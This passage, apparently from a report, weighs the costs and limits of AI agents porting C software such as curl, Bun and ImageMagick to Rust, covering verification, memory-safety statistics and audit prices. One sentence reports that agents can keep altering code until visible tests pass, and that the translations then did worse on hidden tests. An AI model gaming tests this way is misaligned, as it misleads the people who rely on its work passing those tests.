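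Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes Toub's estimate that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. The estimates for Bun and LibJS are similar, and all three come from the people who did the ports. These are no longer isolated cases. In a guide to such migrations, Anthropic says its developers moved ten packages of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines in one month.

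### Two new versions of curl

Bun, LibJS and Copilot were each ported by their own developers. In the autumn of 2026, outsiders published two Rust versions of curl. One, urlx, is described as a reimplementation from scratch. The other uses curl's name, and its developers say it cost $8,600.

Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, says in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* that agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks. He is not surprised, because models have trained on curl's code for years, its documentation is thorough, and thousands of tests and hundreds of programs that use it show how it should behave. ImageMagick's code has also been public for decades, but a port of it can only be checked this well if its tests are equally good.

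Stenberg's main objection is that a port copies a program at one moment, while the original keeps changing. During those three weeks, curl's developers merged over 300 changes that the port lacked, including a little over 200 bug fixes and a few fixes for vulnerabilities. Another month would bring about as many. In Stenberg's view, curl is hard to replace because of the people who keep improving it, rather than the work of writing the code once. They have also kept its interface stable for decades, so programs built for an old version still work with a new one. A new project would need decades to demonstrate the same stability.

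The curl project averages only about 11 changes a day, and Stenberg acknowledges that an agent could translate each one as it appears. If a port starts 300 changes behind and its developers can translate and check 50 a day, they gain 39 a day and catch up in about eight days. Agents can probably write that much, but it is harder to find people who will check it every day for years without the original project's users or income.

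A Rust port is easiest to keep up to date with the original C code while the two still resemble each other, because a change to one C function then belongs in one Rust function. Changes become harder to carry over as developers rewrite the port in a more natural Rust style. The developers have to choose between making the port easy to read and easy to update, unless everyone moves to it and the original stops changing.

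The delay also affects security. By Stenberg's count, a memory-safe language would have prevented only a minority of curl's vulnerabilities in 2026, so a port may well share the others. When curl's developers publish a fix, they also show attackers where to look in any port that doesn't have it yet. This would be a serious problem for ImageMagick, whose developers fixed about a hundred vulnerabilities in two months of the autumn. Someone who had started a port at the beginning of that period would have had to check whether the Rust version shared each one.

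These arguments don't apply to a port by the program's own developers. Bun's team switched completely to Rust after 11 days and now makes its fixes in that version. Stenberg doesn't want curl's developers to port it either, and prefers to keep refining the existing code. Only curl's maintainers can decide to make an outsider's Rust version the official one.

### What each check can establish

Rust's compiler checks how the new program uses memory, but not whether it behaves like the old one. A team can check its behavior in four ways.

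| Check | What a pass shows | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | The port gives the expected result in every case that somebody wrote down | Anything the tests don't cover, such as Bun's limit on file names |
| Differential fuzzing | The old and new programs agree on every input tried | Rare inputs, and mistakes that both programs share |
| Review by models | The reviewing models found no mistake | Whatever those models tend to overlook |
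| Proof of equivalence | The programs agree on every input that meets the stated assumptions | Behaviour outside the assumptions |

A model that reviews a port, like one that audits C code, can notice a mistake without an input that triggers it, as Bun's reviewers did with the memory that was freed too early. But the rate at which it misses mistakes is unknown. If two reviewers each miss 20% of mistakes independently, only 4% get past both. If they are copies of the same model and overlook the same things, as many as 20% could get past both. Kling's use of different models should reduce this overlap. A team could measure the rate by planting mistakes, as in an audit.

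A proof that two versions of a function are equivalent covers every input. For the function `total`, which adds up a list of numbers, the proof is simple enough to do by hand. Assume that the C version receives a valid pointer and the correct length. Both versions start with a sum of 0. If their sums are equal after *i* numbers, they are still equal after *i* + 1, because both versions add the same next number. The sums are therefore equal for lists of any length, provided that they fit in 64 bits. Each number is at most 2³¹ in magnitude, so the sum always fits if the list has fewer than 2³² (about four billion) numbers.

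Testing could not establish this, because even a list of two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible contents. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than half a million years.

The two assumptions matter as much as the argument. If the length is wrong, the C version's behaviour is undefined, so the Rust version has no defined behaviour to match. The same was true of the out-of-bounds write in giflib. Proving that two programs are equivalent first requires stating which inputs the old program handles properly, and for old C code that may not be documented.

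Proofs also become much harder as programs grow. `total` has only one loop, while a picture decoder has many and also requests memory and calls other libraries. Automatic tools often check only a limited number of repetitions of a loop, so their results don't cover longer inputs. A tool may also fail to finish, as happened with VERT. Neither Sumner nor Kling describes trying to prove equivalence. For a program the size of Bun or ImageMagick, a proof is realistic at most for small, self-contained parts, such as the code that unpacks one kind of compressed data.

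### When the old program has few tests

Willison quotes the programmer Paul Dix, who says people often dismiss the Bun port because the agents "had an oracle to compare against". Dix thinks this undersells the achievement. But having an oracle does explain why the agents could work for days with so little supervision. They could see from each failing test that something was wrong and roughly where. With few tests, they would have had little to guide them after the same 16,000 compiler errors.

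Intel's translation of libgit2, made without tests, compiled but crashed on several commands. Passing a visible test suite doesn't show that a translation is correct either, because an agent can keep changing its code until it passes those particular tests. The interpreters that Wang and colleagues translated did worse on hidden tests than on the ones their agents could see.

Better tests also leave fewer mistakes at the end. If the tests catch a share *c* of all translation mistakes, and a team has fixed the *k* mistakes they caught, about *k*(1 − *c*)/*c* remain. Hassnain's retest caught between 20% and 91% of planted bugs. If a team has fixed 100 mistakes, about ten remain at the 91% rate and about 400 at the 20% rate, although every test passes in both cases. The formula assumes that all mistakes are equally easy to catch, but the remaining ones are probably harder, so both estimates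 are probably too low.

A team with few tests can create more by running the C program on many inputs, recording what it does with each, and requiring the Rust version to do the same. An agent can choose the inputs, but the expected results have to come from running the C code. If an agent instead writes them from its own understanding of the code, any misunderstanding in the translation can end up in the tests too.

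Differential fuzzing extends this to inputs that nobody would think of collecting. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fuzzing for Porting Programs* (2025) argues that language models make it reasonable to port libraries that a senior engineer would once have rightly refused to port. But differential fuzzing treats the old program's behaviour as correct, even where nobody wants it. Someone still has to decide which differences matter, which is slow when the people who wrote the C code have left.

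The supply of real files may be the main limit on checking a rewritten image library. Google could compare 30 million GIFs, but ImageMagick reads more than 200 formats, and a volunteer might find only 30 files in some of the obscure ones. If the original and the rewrite agree on all 30, the calculation used for giflib rules out only a disagreement rate above about one file in ten.

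## What a memory-safe port removes and what it leaves

Even a port that behaves exactly like the original program improves security only to the extent that memory errors caused the original's vulnerabilities. Advocates of memory-safe languages often say that memory errors cause about 70% of serious vulnerabilities. They caused 17% of the vulnerabilities that curl's developers confirmed in 2026. Both figures can be right because they describe very different programs.

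### Where the 70% comes from

Microsoft's security team has assessed every vulnerability reported to the company since 2004. Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) attributes about 70% of the vulnerabilities that get a CVE number each year to memory errors in the company's C and C++ code. Chromium's *Memory safety* gives the same share for 912 high- or critical-severity bugs that had affected released versions of the browser since 2015. Half of those memory errors were use-after-frees. CISA cites both figures, along with a Mozilla analysis in which 32 of 34 serious bugs were memory errors.

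These counts cover software from a few large organizations, and none is a sample of C libraries in general. In ImageMagick, memory errors made up about half of the vulnerabilities published in 2026.

Curl's developers review each vulnerability by hand and judge whether a language other than C would probably have prevented it, as daniel.haxx.se's *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025) explains. In November 2026 Stenberg reported that another language would probably have prevented 14 of the year's 81 confirmed vulnerabilities, so a Rust version would still have had the other 67. Stenberg opposes a rewrite and once joked that he may be biased, but he publishes the classification so that others can correct it.

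Earlier counts on his blog show that the avoidable share of vulnerabilities fell, from 51 of 98 (daniel.haxx.se, 2021) to 61 of 150 (daniel.haxx.se, *Making it harder to do wrong*, 2023). Subtracting the first count from the second gives 10 avoidable vulnerabilities out of 52 for the period in between.

| When the vulnerabilities became public | Total | Probably avoidable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
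| Up to March 2021 | 98 | 51 | 52% |
| March 2021 to December 2023 | 52 | 10 | 19% |
| 2026, to November 17 | 81 | 14 | 17% |

The share had therefore fallen to about a fifth before language models could audit C well, unless the developers reclassified many old cases. Curl's developers began fuzzing it in 2017, and they have added tests and analysis tools over the years. Fuzzers and sanitizers are good at finding memory errors but miss most other flaws, which may explain why the flaws still turning up are mostly of other kinds. A logic error that the developers fixed in December 2024 had been in the code for almost 25 years, and Stenberg pointed out that Rust would not have prevented it.

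Severity explains some of the gap between curl and Chromium. Chromium's figure covers only serious bugs, while most of curl's recent vulnerabilities are minor. In late 2024, according to OSNews, about 40% of all curl vulnerabilities were due to C, compared with about 50% of the high and critical ones. That ten-point difference is too small to explain the whole gap. The programs also do different work. Curl mostly moves data, whereas scripts in a web page constantly make a browser create and discard objects, which leads to many opportunities for use-after-free bugs.

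Counting the vulnerabilities a port removes can understate its security benefit, because attackers exploit some vulnerabilities more than others. ITPro's *Inside Google’s “promising and pragmatic” approach to fixing software development’s memory safety* reports Google's estimate that memory errors make up 75% of the vulnerabilities used in zero-day exploits. That share doesn't hold for every program, since none of the three ImageMagick vulnerabilities that CISA lists as exploited was a memory error.

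### What happened in Android

Android has the longest record of a large system moving to memory-safe languages. Around 2019, its developers began writing more new code in these languages, including Rust, and left most of the existing C and C++ in place. The figures below come from Google (2024), ThreatDown, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

| Year | Memory-error vulnerabilities | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
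|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
| 2025 | | under 20% |

The number of memory errors fell as well as their share, which would also have fallen if people had only reported more flaws of other kinds. The absolute numbers imply that Android's other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 114 in 2024. Google was also making its C and C++ code safer during these years, and thinks this may have helped reduce memory errors.

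Vander Stoep also compares the density of memory errors in Rust with that in C and C++. Android's developers had found one potential memory-error vulnerability in its roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines.

A rate based on one case is very uncertain. But if the true rate were above about 1.1 per million lines, developers would have had less than a 3% chance of finding only one case in five million lines, and even 1.1 is about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. A better objection is that people have had much longer to search the C and C++ code. If they have so far found only one in a hundred of the memory errors in the Rust code, its true density is 20 per million lines, which is still a fiftieth of the rate for C and C++.

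About 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines, is inside unsafe blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they would contain about 200 vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep suggests several reasons why they seem much safer: Rust keeps most of its checks on inside an unsafe block, programmers hide the unsafe code behind safe functions, and reviewers look at unsafe code more closely.

The last of these reasons may not apply to a port by agents. Bun has a similar share of unsafe code, but no person has read all of it. A transpiler's output, with 70% of its lines unsafe, differs even more from the code that Vander Stoep measured.

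### Old code and new code

Android's memory errors declined even though most of its code was still in C and C++. Google explains this by the way vulnerabilities age. People gradually find and fix the ones in existing code, so a piece of code that nobody changes gets safer. If a vulnerability survives for λ years on average, and survival times follow an exponential distribution, then the density of vulnerabilities in code that is *t* years old is

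density(*t*) = density(0) × e^(−*t*/λ)

The average vulnerability lifetime in Android and Chromium was about 2.5 years, so new code should have e², or 7.4, times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. Google also cites a study of many open-source projects in which vulnerability lifetimes give a factor of 3.4, which corresponds to an average lifetime of about 4.1 years.

Google simulated a codebase that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to move its new code to safe languages. By the end, the codebase contained more unsafe code than at the start but far fewer memory errors, because most of the unsafe code was old.

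This is an argument against porting old code first. If the formula still holds at ten years, a million lines of ten-year-old C would contain as many memory errors as 18,000 to 87,000 lines of new C. Cybersecurity Dive quotes Google's conclusion that "the problem is overwhelmingly with new code" and that rewrites bring less benefit as code gets older. Google's advice is to write new code in a safe language, make it easy to connect to the old code, and leave most of the old code alone.

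For programs like ImageMagick, the argument is weaker than it looks. The lifetimes include only known vulnerabilities, and they vary a lot between projects. As of July 2025, curl's 167 known vulnerabilities of all kinds had survived for about eight years on average, and twelve of them (7%) had survived for more than twenty. An exponential distribution with an average of eight years predicts 8%, while one with an average of 2.5 years predicts about one in 3,000. So the exponential model fits curl well, but vulnerability density declines much more slowly, and five-year-old code has about half the density of new code.

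Google also published its analysis in 2024, before language models began finding bugs that fuzzers had missed for decades, so its estimates of vulnerability lifetimes may be too short. Risk depends on who supplies the code's input as well as on vulnerability density, so an old image decoder that reads strangers' files may deserve a port more than newer code that reads only the administrator's settings.

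Arguments for porting tend to leave out that a port is new code, without the years of bug fixes that the old code has had. Rust prevents most new memory errors, but porting can still introduce every other kind of bug.

### Forty-four advisories without a memory error

The best evidence on those other mistakes comes from Ubuntu. GNU coreutils is a set of small C programs for basic jobs such as copying, deleting and listing files. Programmers have been rewriting them in Rust since 2013 in the uutils project, and Ubuntu made the Rust versions its default in release 25.10. People wrote uutils from scratch, so a model translating C may make different mistakes.

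Canonical hired the security firm Zellic to audit uutils before releasing Ubuntu 26.04, its next long-term version. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports that Zellic found 113 issues in two rounds. *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports that seven of the 73 issues in the first round were critical and eleven were high severity. Canonical published 44 of the 113 as CVEs. *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) reproduces all 44 descriptions, and none describes a memory error. The 44 CVEs fall roughly into the following groups.

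| Kind of flaw | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Another user can interfere between two steps of a file operation | 12 |
| Wrong permissions, ownership or security labels | 5 |
| Text or file names that are not valid UTF-8 | 5 |
| Safeguards for the root or current directory that don't always work | 3 |
| Failures reported as success | 3 |
| Other logic errors and differences from GNU | 16 |

The twelve in the first row are mostly *race conditions*, in which a program checks a file and then opens it by name, and someone else replaces the file in between. Rust's ownership rules stop two parts of a program from interfering with each other's memory, but they don't stop other users from changing files on the disk.

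corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, an analysis by a Rust consultancy, argues that this mistake may even be easier to make in Rust than in C. The most convenient functions in Rust's standard library take a file's name and look it up again each time, while C programmers more naturally keep working with a file they have already opened. A translator that replaces careful C with the usual Rust function could therefore add a race condition that the original didn't have.

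The UTF-8 flaws also come from the habit of using Rust's ordinary text type, which accepts only valid UTF-8, the standard text encoding. Unix allows almost any bytes in a file name. Some of the tools silently changed the invalid bytes, and `sort` crashed.

Many of the remaining flaws matter because scripts depend on what the GNU tools do. The port's `chmod`, which sets file permissions, reported success if it succeeded on the last file, even if it had failed on earlier ones. A script that relied on this report could leave files with the wrong permissions. According to *Rust Coreutils 0.9.0 Release*, matching GNU's behaviour resolves many of the 44 flaws.

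corrode lists nine bugs, mostly memory errors, that GNU coreutils, the C version, fixed between 2021 and 2026, and says that uutils, the Rust version, had none in a comparable period. Funk, who helps maintain GNU coreutils, replied on Hacker News that uutils had shipped one, though another commenter noted that this was before Ubuntu adopted uutils. Even with that correction, the Rust tools have a much better record on memory errors, but they lack some of the protection that decades of fixes had built into the C tools.

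Canonical kept GNU's `cp`, `mv` and `rm` in Ubuntu 26.04 because of the race conditions. By late May, it was also keeping GNU's `df` and `true`, according to *Move all utilities to use rust-coreutils as provider* (Johnsson, 2026). When Ubuntu's developers later tried the Rust `cp` again, they could no longer build the system's live images because it handled one combination of options differently from GNU's. They went back to the GNU version, according to *Ubuntu Reverts Rust cp After It Breaks Live Image Builds* (Borisov).

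The original software also keeps changing. heise online's *Rust Coreutils 0.9.0* reports that the number of failed GNU tests rose from 21 to 56 when uutils switched to a newer GNU version as its reference. The project attributes the rise to 25 new tests and says that nothing got worse, but 25 tests can't account for all 35 additional failures.

### Crashes and memory errors in Rust code

In the same spring, a search with language models found a very different mix of flaws in Wasmtime, a Rust program that runs untrusted code in a sandbox. Wasmtime translates that code into machine instructions, which must not access memory outside the sandbox. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) lists 11 vulnerabilities found in three weeks of work, two of them critical. Going by their titles, five involved access to memory outside the permitted area, three let an input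 crash the program, two leaked data, and one was a miscalculated value.

Three of the five memory problems, including both critical ones, were in Wasmtime's own compilers. Rust checks a compiler's own code but not the machine instructions the compiler produces, so a compiler written entirely in safe Rust can still generate a program that misuses memory. Researchers had formally verified the part that contained one of the critical flaws, but nobody had updated the proof after a later change to the code. Once the developers updated it, the verification flagged the same bug. ImageMagick isn't a compiler, so a port of it should have few flaws of this kind.

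A Rust port could still crash in many places, because Rust's bounds checks stop the program when an index is out of range. A fault in a library can crash the whole program that uses it. Programmers can have the function return an error instead, but they have to do this wherever bad input might arrive.

In the audit of Rust packages, Sergei G found such crashes and also a few ways memory errors could still occur. In some cases, a program truncated a large number to fit a smaller type, and unsafe code then relied on the result. In others, calling code could make a function that looked safe break Rust's memory rules. Two of the bugs were in the Rust code that Chromium uses to process images.

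Some programs can't avoid unsafe code. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a memory error in a *virtual machine monitor*, which lets a cloud company run many customers' systems on one computer and keeps them apart. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, but a program that works so closely with hardware has to handle raw addresses somewhere. The flaw was in code that does this, and it let a customer's system write into the host's memory. An attacker could easily have used it to crash the host, though the model didn't manage to write a working exploit.

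Carlini and colleagues did not name the program. On the same day, AWS described a similar flaw in Firecracker, its Rust virtual machine monitor, in *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) and thanked Anthropic for reporting it. Neither company has said whether the two flaws are the same. The Firecracker flaw was in an optional feature and did not affect any AWS service.

The near miss in Android, a buffer overflow in the AVIF image library CrabbyAVIF, was also in unsafe Rust. Developers fixed it before any public release. Programmers may use unsafe code in image decoders for speed or to exchange data with C, even though decoders don't need direct access to hardware.

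### The code around the port

Porting a program to a memory-safe language leaves the C libraries it uses unchanged. When curl's developers counted memory allocations during the download of a single web page, curl's own code made about 134 of more than 54,000, and the OpenSSL encryption library made nearly all the rest. With Rustls, an encryption library written in Rust, the total was 2,176. These counts don't measure vulnerabilities, but they show how little of the work a Rust version of curl would make safer if it still used OpenSSL.

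If a team ported only ImageMagick, the libraries that decode JPEG, PNG and TIFF files would still be in C. These formats are among those that strangers are most likely to upload.

A Rust program also brings new dependencies. One user counted 409 bundled Rust packages in Ubuntu's source package for uutils. Zellic's audit did not cover how Ubuntu builds and packages the tools, and Canonical's developers did not say in the discussion whether anyone had audited the bundled packages.

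### Measures short of a full port

A sandbox also helps against the flaws that a port leaves, but browsers can add only so many sandboxes. Each one needs its own process, and running more processes on a phone makes Android close background apps more often. Chromium's developers write that they are reaching the limits of sandboxing, and that a single process still has to handle complex network data from many websites.

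A website that resizes pictures can start ImageMagick in a new process for each picture, with access to one input file and one output file and no network connection. This would limit the damage from memory errors in the outside libraries and from many of the policy flaws that a port would leave in place. An attacker could still crash the process, but the next picture would be handled by a new one.

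Developers can also add checks to the existing code. Chromium's plans for C++ include bounds checks in its standard libraries, automatic memory management, a ban on raw pointers, and processors that detect some memory errors. Its developers expect some loss of speed. Adding checks to C is harder because a tool first has to work out how long each array is, as it would for a translation into Rust. A commenter on Hacker News describes an automatic conversion of the download program wget into a memory-safe subset of C++. The conversion replaces each unsafe element with a checked one, so the program should behave almost exactly as before but run slightly slower. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one program and the commenter's username suggests a connection with the tool.

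Some protection requires no changes to the code. Android's memory allocator, Scudo, surrounds some blocks of memory with regions the program cannot access. This made the overflow in CrabbyAVIF impossible to exploit and caused a visible crash that helped the developers find it. Such an allocator protects C code in the same way.

A team can also port only the parsers, the code that interprets files and messages from outside. Chromium has replaced its parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions. Its security rules allow code to have at most two of three risky properties: handling untrusted data, being written in an unsafe language, and running with high privileges. Moving a parser to Rust removes the second, so the browser no longer has to start a separate process for the parser.

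Developers could apply this approach to ImageMagick by first replacing the external libraries that read JPEG, PNG and TIFF with Rust versions that keep the same interface, as Google did with giflib. ImageMagick could then decode the most common uploads in Rust while its own half a million lines stayed in C. Attackers could still exploit memory bugs in its own decoders for rarer formats, unless the administrator turned those formats off.

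## What an audit costs and what a port costs

Published prices for audits and ports mostly cover the use of a model and leave out people's time. This section calculates all labour costs at about $135 an hour, a rate based on IFP's budget for rewriting open-source C. That budget includes $200,000 a year for a Rust engineer's salary plus 40% for benefits and taxes, a total of $280,000.

### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

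Carlini and colleagues report that searching OpenBSD with Mythos Preview cost under $20,000 for a thousand runs, or less than $20 a run. The search found the 27-year-old crash bug and several dozen other things. The run that found the crash bug cost under $50, but nobody could tell beforehand which run would succeed, so finding it meant paying for the whole search. If one run in a thousand finds the bug, at $20 a run, finding it costs $20,000 on average.

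The price per finding for the others depends on whether one counts all findings, only confirmed ones or only patched ones. Suppose "several dozen" means 50. Across all the open-source code Anthropic has searched, reviewers confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, and by November maintainers were known to have patched 12% of the findings reported to them. Applying those rates to OpenBSD gives the following prices.

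| Divide $20,000 by | Number | Price of each |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | $20 |
| Findings | 50 (assumed) | $400 |
| Confirmed bugs | 47 | $430 |
| Patched bugs | 6 | $3,300 |

Only the first row uses OpenBSD's own numbers. The last price would fall to $430 if the maintainers patched everything, but that figure excludes the cost of their work. IFP assumes that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000, so 47 fixes would cost $141,000, seven times as much as the search.

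The team's several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000. If "several hundred" means between 300 and 700, each run cost $14 to $33, similar to a run on OpenBSD. FFmpeg's developers had fixed three of the additional vulnerabilities by the time the team published its results in April, or about $3,300 per fix. These prices would not hold for a second search of the same code, because later runs tend to find fewer new bugs for the same money.

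### DARPA's figure of $152

The lowest well-known price is an average of about $152 per "competition task", from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025 (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025). In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, looking for vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in open-source C and Java projects.

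A task could involve much less than finding and fixing a bug. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, a set of slides by the programme's manager, Carney, lists four kinds of success: an input that proves a vulnerability exists, a patch, a correct judgement of somebody else's bug report, and a bundle linking such results. Yet *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives $152 as the average cost of both finding and patching a vulnerability.

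The $152 figure doesn't match the teams' total spending either. They spent $359,000, of which $82,000 went on models and the rest on computing. At $152 per success, the total would have paid for about 2,360 successes, but the teams' scores allow for at most about 700. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the fewest points that each kind of success could earn, and dividing the teams' points by those minimums gives this upper limit. The model spending alone would have paid for about 540 successes, which is below the limit. So the $152 probably leaves out the computing, unless DARPA also counted submissions that earned no points.

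The full $359,000 gives much higher prices.

| Divide $359,000 by | Number | Price of each |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found, planted or real | 72 | $5,000 |
| Vulnerabilities patched, planted or real | 54 | $6,600 |
| Planted vulnerabilities that an ordinary fuzzer missed | 22 | $16,300 |
| Real vulnerabilities found | 18 | $19,900 |
| Real vulnerabilities patched | 11 | $32,600 |

The last three prices are too high because they divide the cost of the whole contest by only part of its results. All five also include the work of seven teams that often found the same bugs. The winning team used 87% of its $85,000 computing allowance and 59% of its $50,000 in model credits, or about $103,000 in total. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real vulnerabilities, 12 of them patched, which lowers the last two prices to $14,400 and $29,900. In DARPA's original count, the teams had patched 11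 real vulnerabilities in Java projects and none of the six in C.

Ordinary fuzzing was far cheaper for the bugs it could find. Zhang and colleagues ran standard fuzzers in parallel on the same projects and found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, including 30 of the 40 in C, in 8,906 processor-hours. At five cents an hour, a plausible cloud price, that is about $450, or $13 per vulnerability. The organisers had deliberately made many of the C vulnerabilities easy for a fuzzer to find, so bugs will cost more to find in real code that people have fuzzed for years.

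In the same paper, reviewing fixes cost far more than generating them. Two patching agents, both running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tried to fix the 63 vulnerabilities, at a total model cost of $341. They produced 110 fixes that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. Reviewers then spent two person-weeks checking these by hand and rejected 46. At $280,000 a year, their time cost about $10,800, some 30 times the model cost. Each of the 64 correct fixes cost about $5 in model use, or about $174 including review.

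One rejected patch, for the image library libavif, stopped the crash but gave some pixels at the edges of pictures the wrong colour. Current models would probably write fewer bad patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is several generations old, but somebody would still have to check for mistakes like this one.

### The price of a ported line

Ports are easier to compare, because the size of the original program is usually known.

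| Port to Rust | Original lines | Model cost | Cost per original line |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl, by outsiders | 185,000 of C | $8,600 | $0.05 |
| Bun | 535,496 of Zig | $165,000 | $0.31 |
| zopfli, by Syzygy | just over 3,000 of C | $2,500 | $0.83 |
| zopfli, by Rustine | 2,937 of C | under $0.71 | $0.0002 |

The curl figure is the developers' own claim, which Stenberg repeats. He counted the lines himself.

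The cost of porting Bun is the best documented. Sumner reports 5.9 billion tokens of new input, 72 billion tokens of cached input, and 690 million tokens of output. For every line of Zig, the agents read about 11,000 new tokens, reread 134,000 and wrote 1,300. A finished line of code is about ten tokens long, so most of what they wrote was reasoning, reviews, or code they later replaced.

Sumner doesn't break down the $165,000, but prices of $10 per million tokens for new input, $1 for stored input and $50 for output would give almost exactly that total.

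| Kind of token | Millions | Assumed price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 5,900 | $10 | $59,000 |
| Stored input | 72,000 | $1 | $72,000 |
| Output | 690 | $50 | $34,500 |
| Total | | | $165,500 |

At these prices, the largest expense was having the agents reread text. Without the discount for stored input, the port would have cost over $800,000. Anthropic employees don't pay for their tokens, as Willison points out, so the $165,000 is what an outside customer would have paid.

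Sumner estimated that doing the work by hand would take three engineers one year, which comes to $840,000, or $1.57 a line. Using the model cost about a fifth of that.

The two prices for porting Zopfli, a compression program, differ by a factor of about 3,500. *Syzygy* (2024) describes a research system that used OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini to generate many candidate translations of each function. The system kept only those that compiled without unsafe code and gave the same results as the C. This took about 15 hours and $2,500, though the developers thought better settings could cut the cost to $1,500. Dehghan and colleagues put Syzygy's cost at about $800, or $0.27 a line, but the $2,500 figure comes from the Syzygy paper itself.

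Dehghan and colleagues' Rustine, which relies mostly on a cheap model, left a few unsafe constructs in its translation of zopfli, while Syzygy left none. Rustine's translation passed 40 assertions. Syzygy's developers compared theirs with the C program on a million inputs and found a crash that their earlier tests had missed. The two systems may differ less in quality than in price, but 40 assertions are too few to tell.

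### The Great Refactor's budget

Of these prices, only IFP's figure for its proposed Great Refactor includes a full staff. The project would cost $98.15 million over five years to port 100 million lines, or $0.98 a line. IFP divides the money as follows.

| Item | Five-year cost | Per line |
|---|---|---|
| 43 staff | $69.9 million | $0.70 |
| Grants to open-source maintainers | $10 million | $0.10 |
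| Rent, legal costs, travel and other overheads | $8.25 million | $0.08 |
| Outside security tests and bug bounties | $5 million | $0.05 |
| Model use | $5 million | $0.05 |

Models take up only 5% of the budget if they cost five cents a line, as the curl port reportedly did. At Bun's price, the models would cost $31 million and the whole project about $124 million.

Even with 43 staff, people would not read most of the code. The budget includes 15 Rust engineers to validate the translations, so each would be responsible for 6.7 million lines of the original code over five years, or more than 5,000 every working day. The engineers would check only samples unless the project hired many more of them.

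IFP estimates that the project would save $2 billion. It assumes that 0.5% of vulnerabilities are exploited, at an average cost of $4.8 million each, and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000. Avoiding one therefore saves an average of 0.005 × $4.8 million + $3,000, or $27,000. To save $2 billion, the project would have to avoid about 74,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities, or 740 per million lines. IFP doesn't state that number, but it is close to the 1,000 per million lines that Google gives for Android's old C and C++ code. Nearly nine-tenths of the $27,000 comes from the few vulnerabilities that are exploited, so the estimate is much more sensitive to the share exploited than to the cost of a fix.

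### ImageMagick at these prices

Nobody appears to have published a price for porting ImageMagick, but multiplying its roughly 500,000 lines by the per-line prices above gives a rough range.

| Price taken from | Per line | For 500,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| curl | $0.05 | $23,000 |
| Syzygy, as cited by Dehghan and colleagues | $0.27 | $136,000 |
| Bun | $0.31 | $154,000 |
| Syzygy's own paper | $0.83 | $417,000 |
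| The Great Refactor, including staff | $0.98 | $491,000 |

Bun is the closest match in size, and its port is in daily use, so $154,000 is the most reasonable single estimate of the model cost. If ImageMagick's half million lines include comments, which Bun's line count excludes, the estimate is somewhat too high. It is too low if ImageMagick's tests are weaker than Bun's and the team has to write more before porting.

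At Rustine's price, the total would be $121, but that price comes from a program less than a hundredth of ImageMagick's size. Going by the prices for curl and Bun, porting the outside libraries would add $46,000 to $310,000 per million lines, and ImageMagick can use several million lines of library code.

An audit of ImageMagick on the scale of the OpenBSD search would cost about $20,000. A port at the price of Bun's would cost as much as seven or eight such audits, counting only the cost of using the models.

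### Costs missing from these prices

Most of what these prices omit is people's work. The table gives examples at $135 an hour.

| Missing cost | Example | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Sumner's 11 days with the agents | $12,000 |
| Review of patches | Two person-weeks for 110 fixes | $10,800 |
| Repair of a translation | 4.5 hours per program, on average, for Rustine | $600 |
| Triage and patching | 47 bugs at IFP's $3,000 each | $141,000 |
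| Upkeep of a second version | Ten minutes for each change to curl | $90,000 a year |
| Lost compatibility | 19 known regressions in Bun | Unknown |

In Rustine's case the omission matters because the models cost an average of $0.48 per program, while the developer who repaired a faulty translation cost over a thousand times as much. Larger programs generally took longer to repair. With up to ten hours for each program, the developer got 11 of them to pass every assertion, but two still failed some. One of these was lodepng, a library for reading and writing PNG images, which failed about a quarter of its assertions.

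The upkeep figure applies only to a port made by outsiders. The curl developers make about 11 changes a day, or 4,000 a year. If a person spends ten minutes checking the translation of each change, the checking takes about 670 hours a year and costs $90,000, more than ten times the price of the port.

Sumner's $165,000 covers only the work up to the merge. The bill for the later fixes, security reviews and fuzzing is unpublished.

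A port can also be slower than the original, though Bun became slightly faster after its port. Syzygy's version of zopfli took up to 3.67 times as long to run as the C version, with both optimised by the compiler. A website that converts millions of pictures a day would need several times as many servers after a slowdown like zopfli's, and the extra servers could soon cost more than the port.

Published prices are for ports that worked, so they leave out the money spent on failed attempts. If one attempt in three fails after spending its full budget, each success costs one and a half times the published price. The same problem affects the two audits that Carlini and colleagues chose to describe.

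### When a port pays for itself

A port has a large cost at the start, while audits and repairs cost money every year. The program still needs audits after a port, because Rust prevents only some kinds of vulnerability. Let

- *a* be the yearly cost of running the audit,
- *n* the number of vulnerabilities it finds each year,
- *c* the cost of confirming and fixing one,
- *s* the share of them that a port would have avoided,
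- *P* the one-off cost of the port, including checks, and
- *U* the extra yearly cost of keeping the port up to date.

Over *T* years, the two choices cost

audits alone: *T*(*a* + *nc*)

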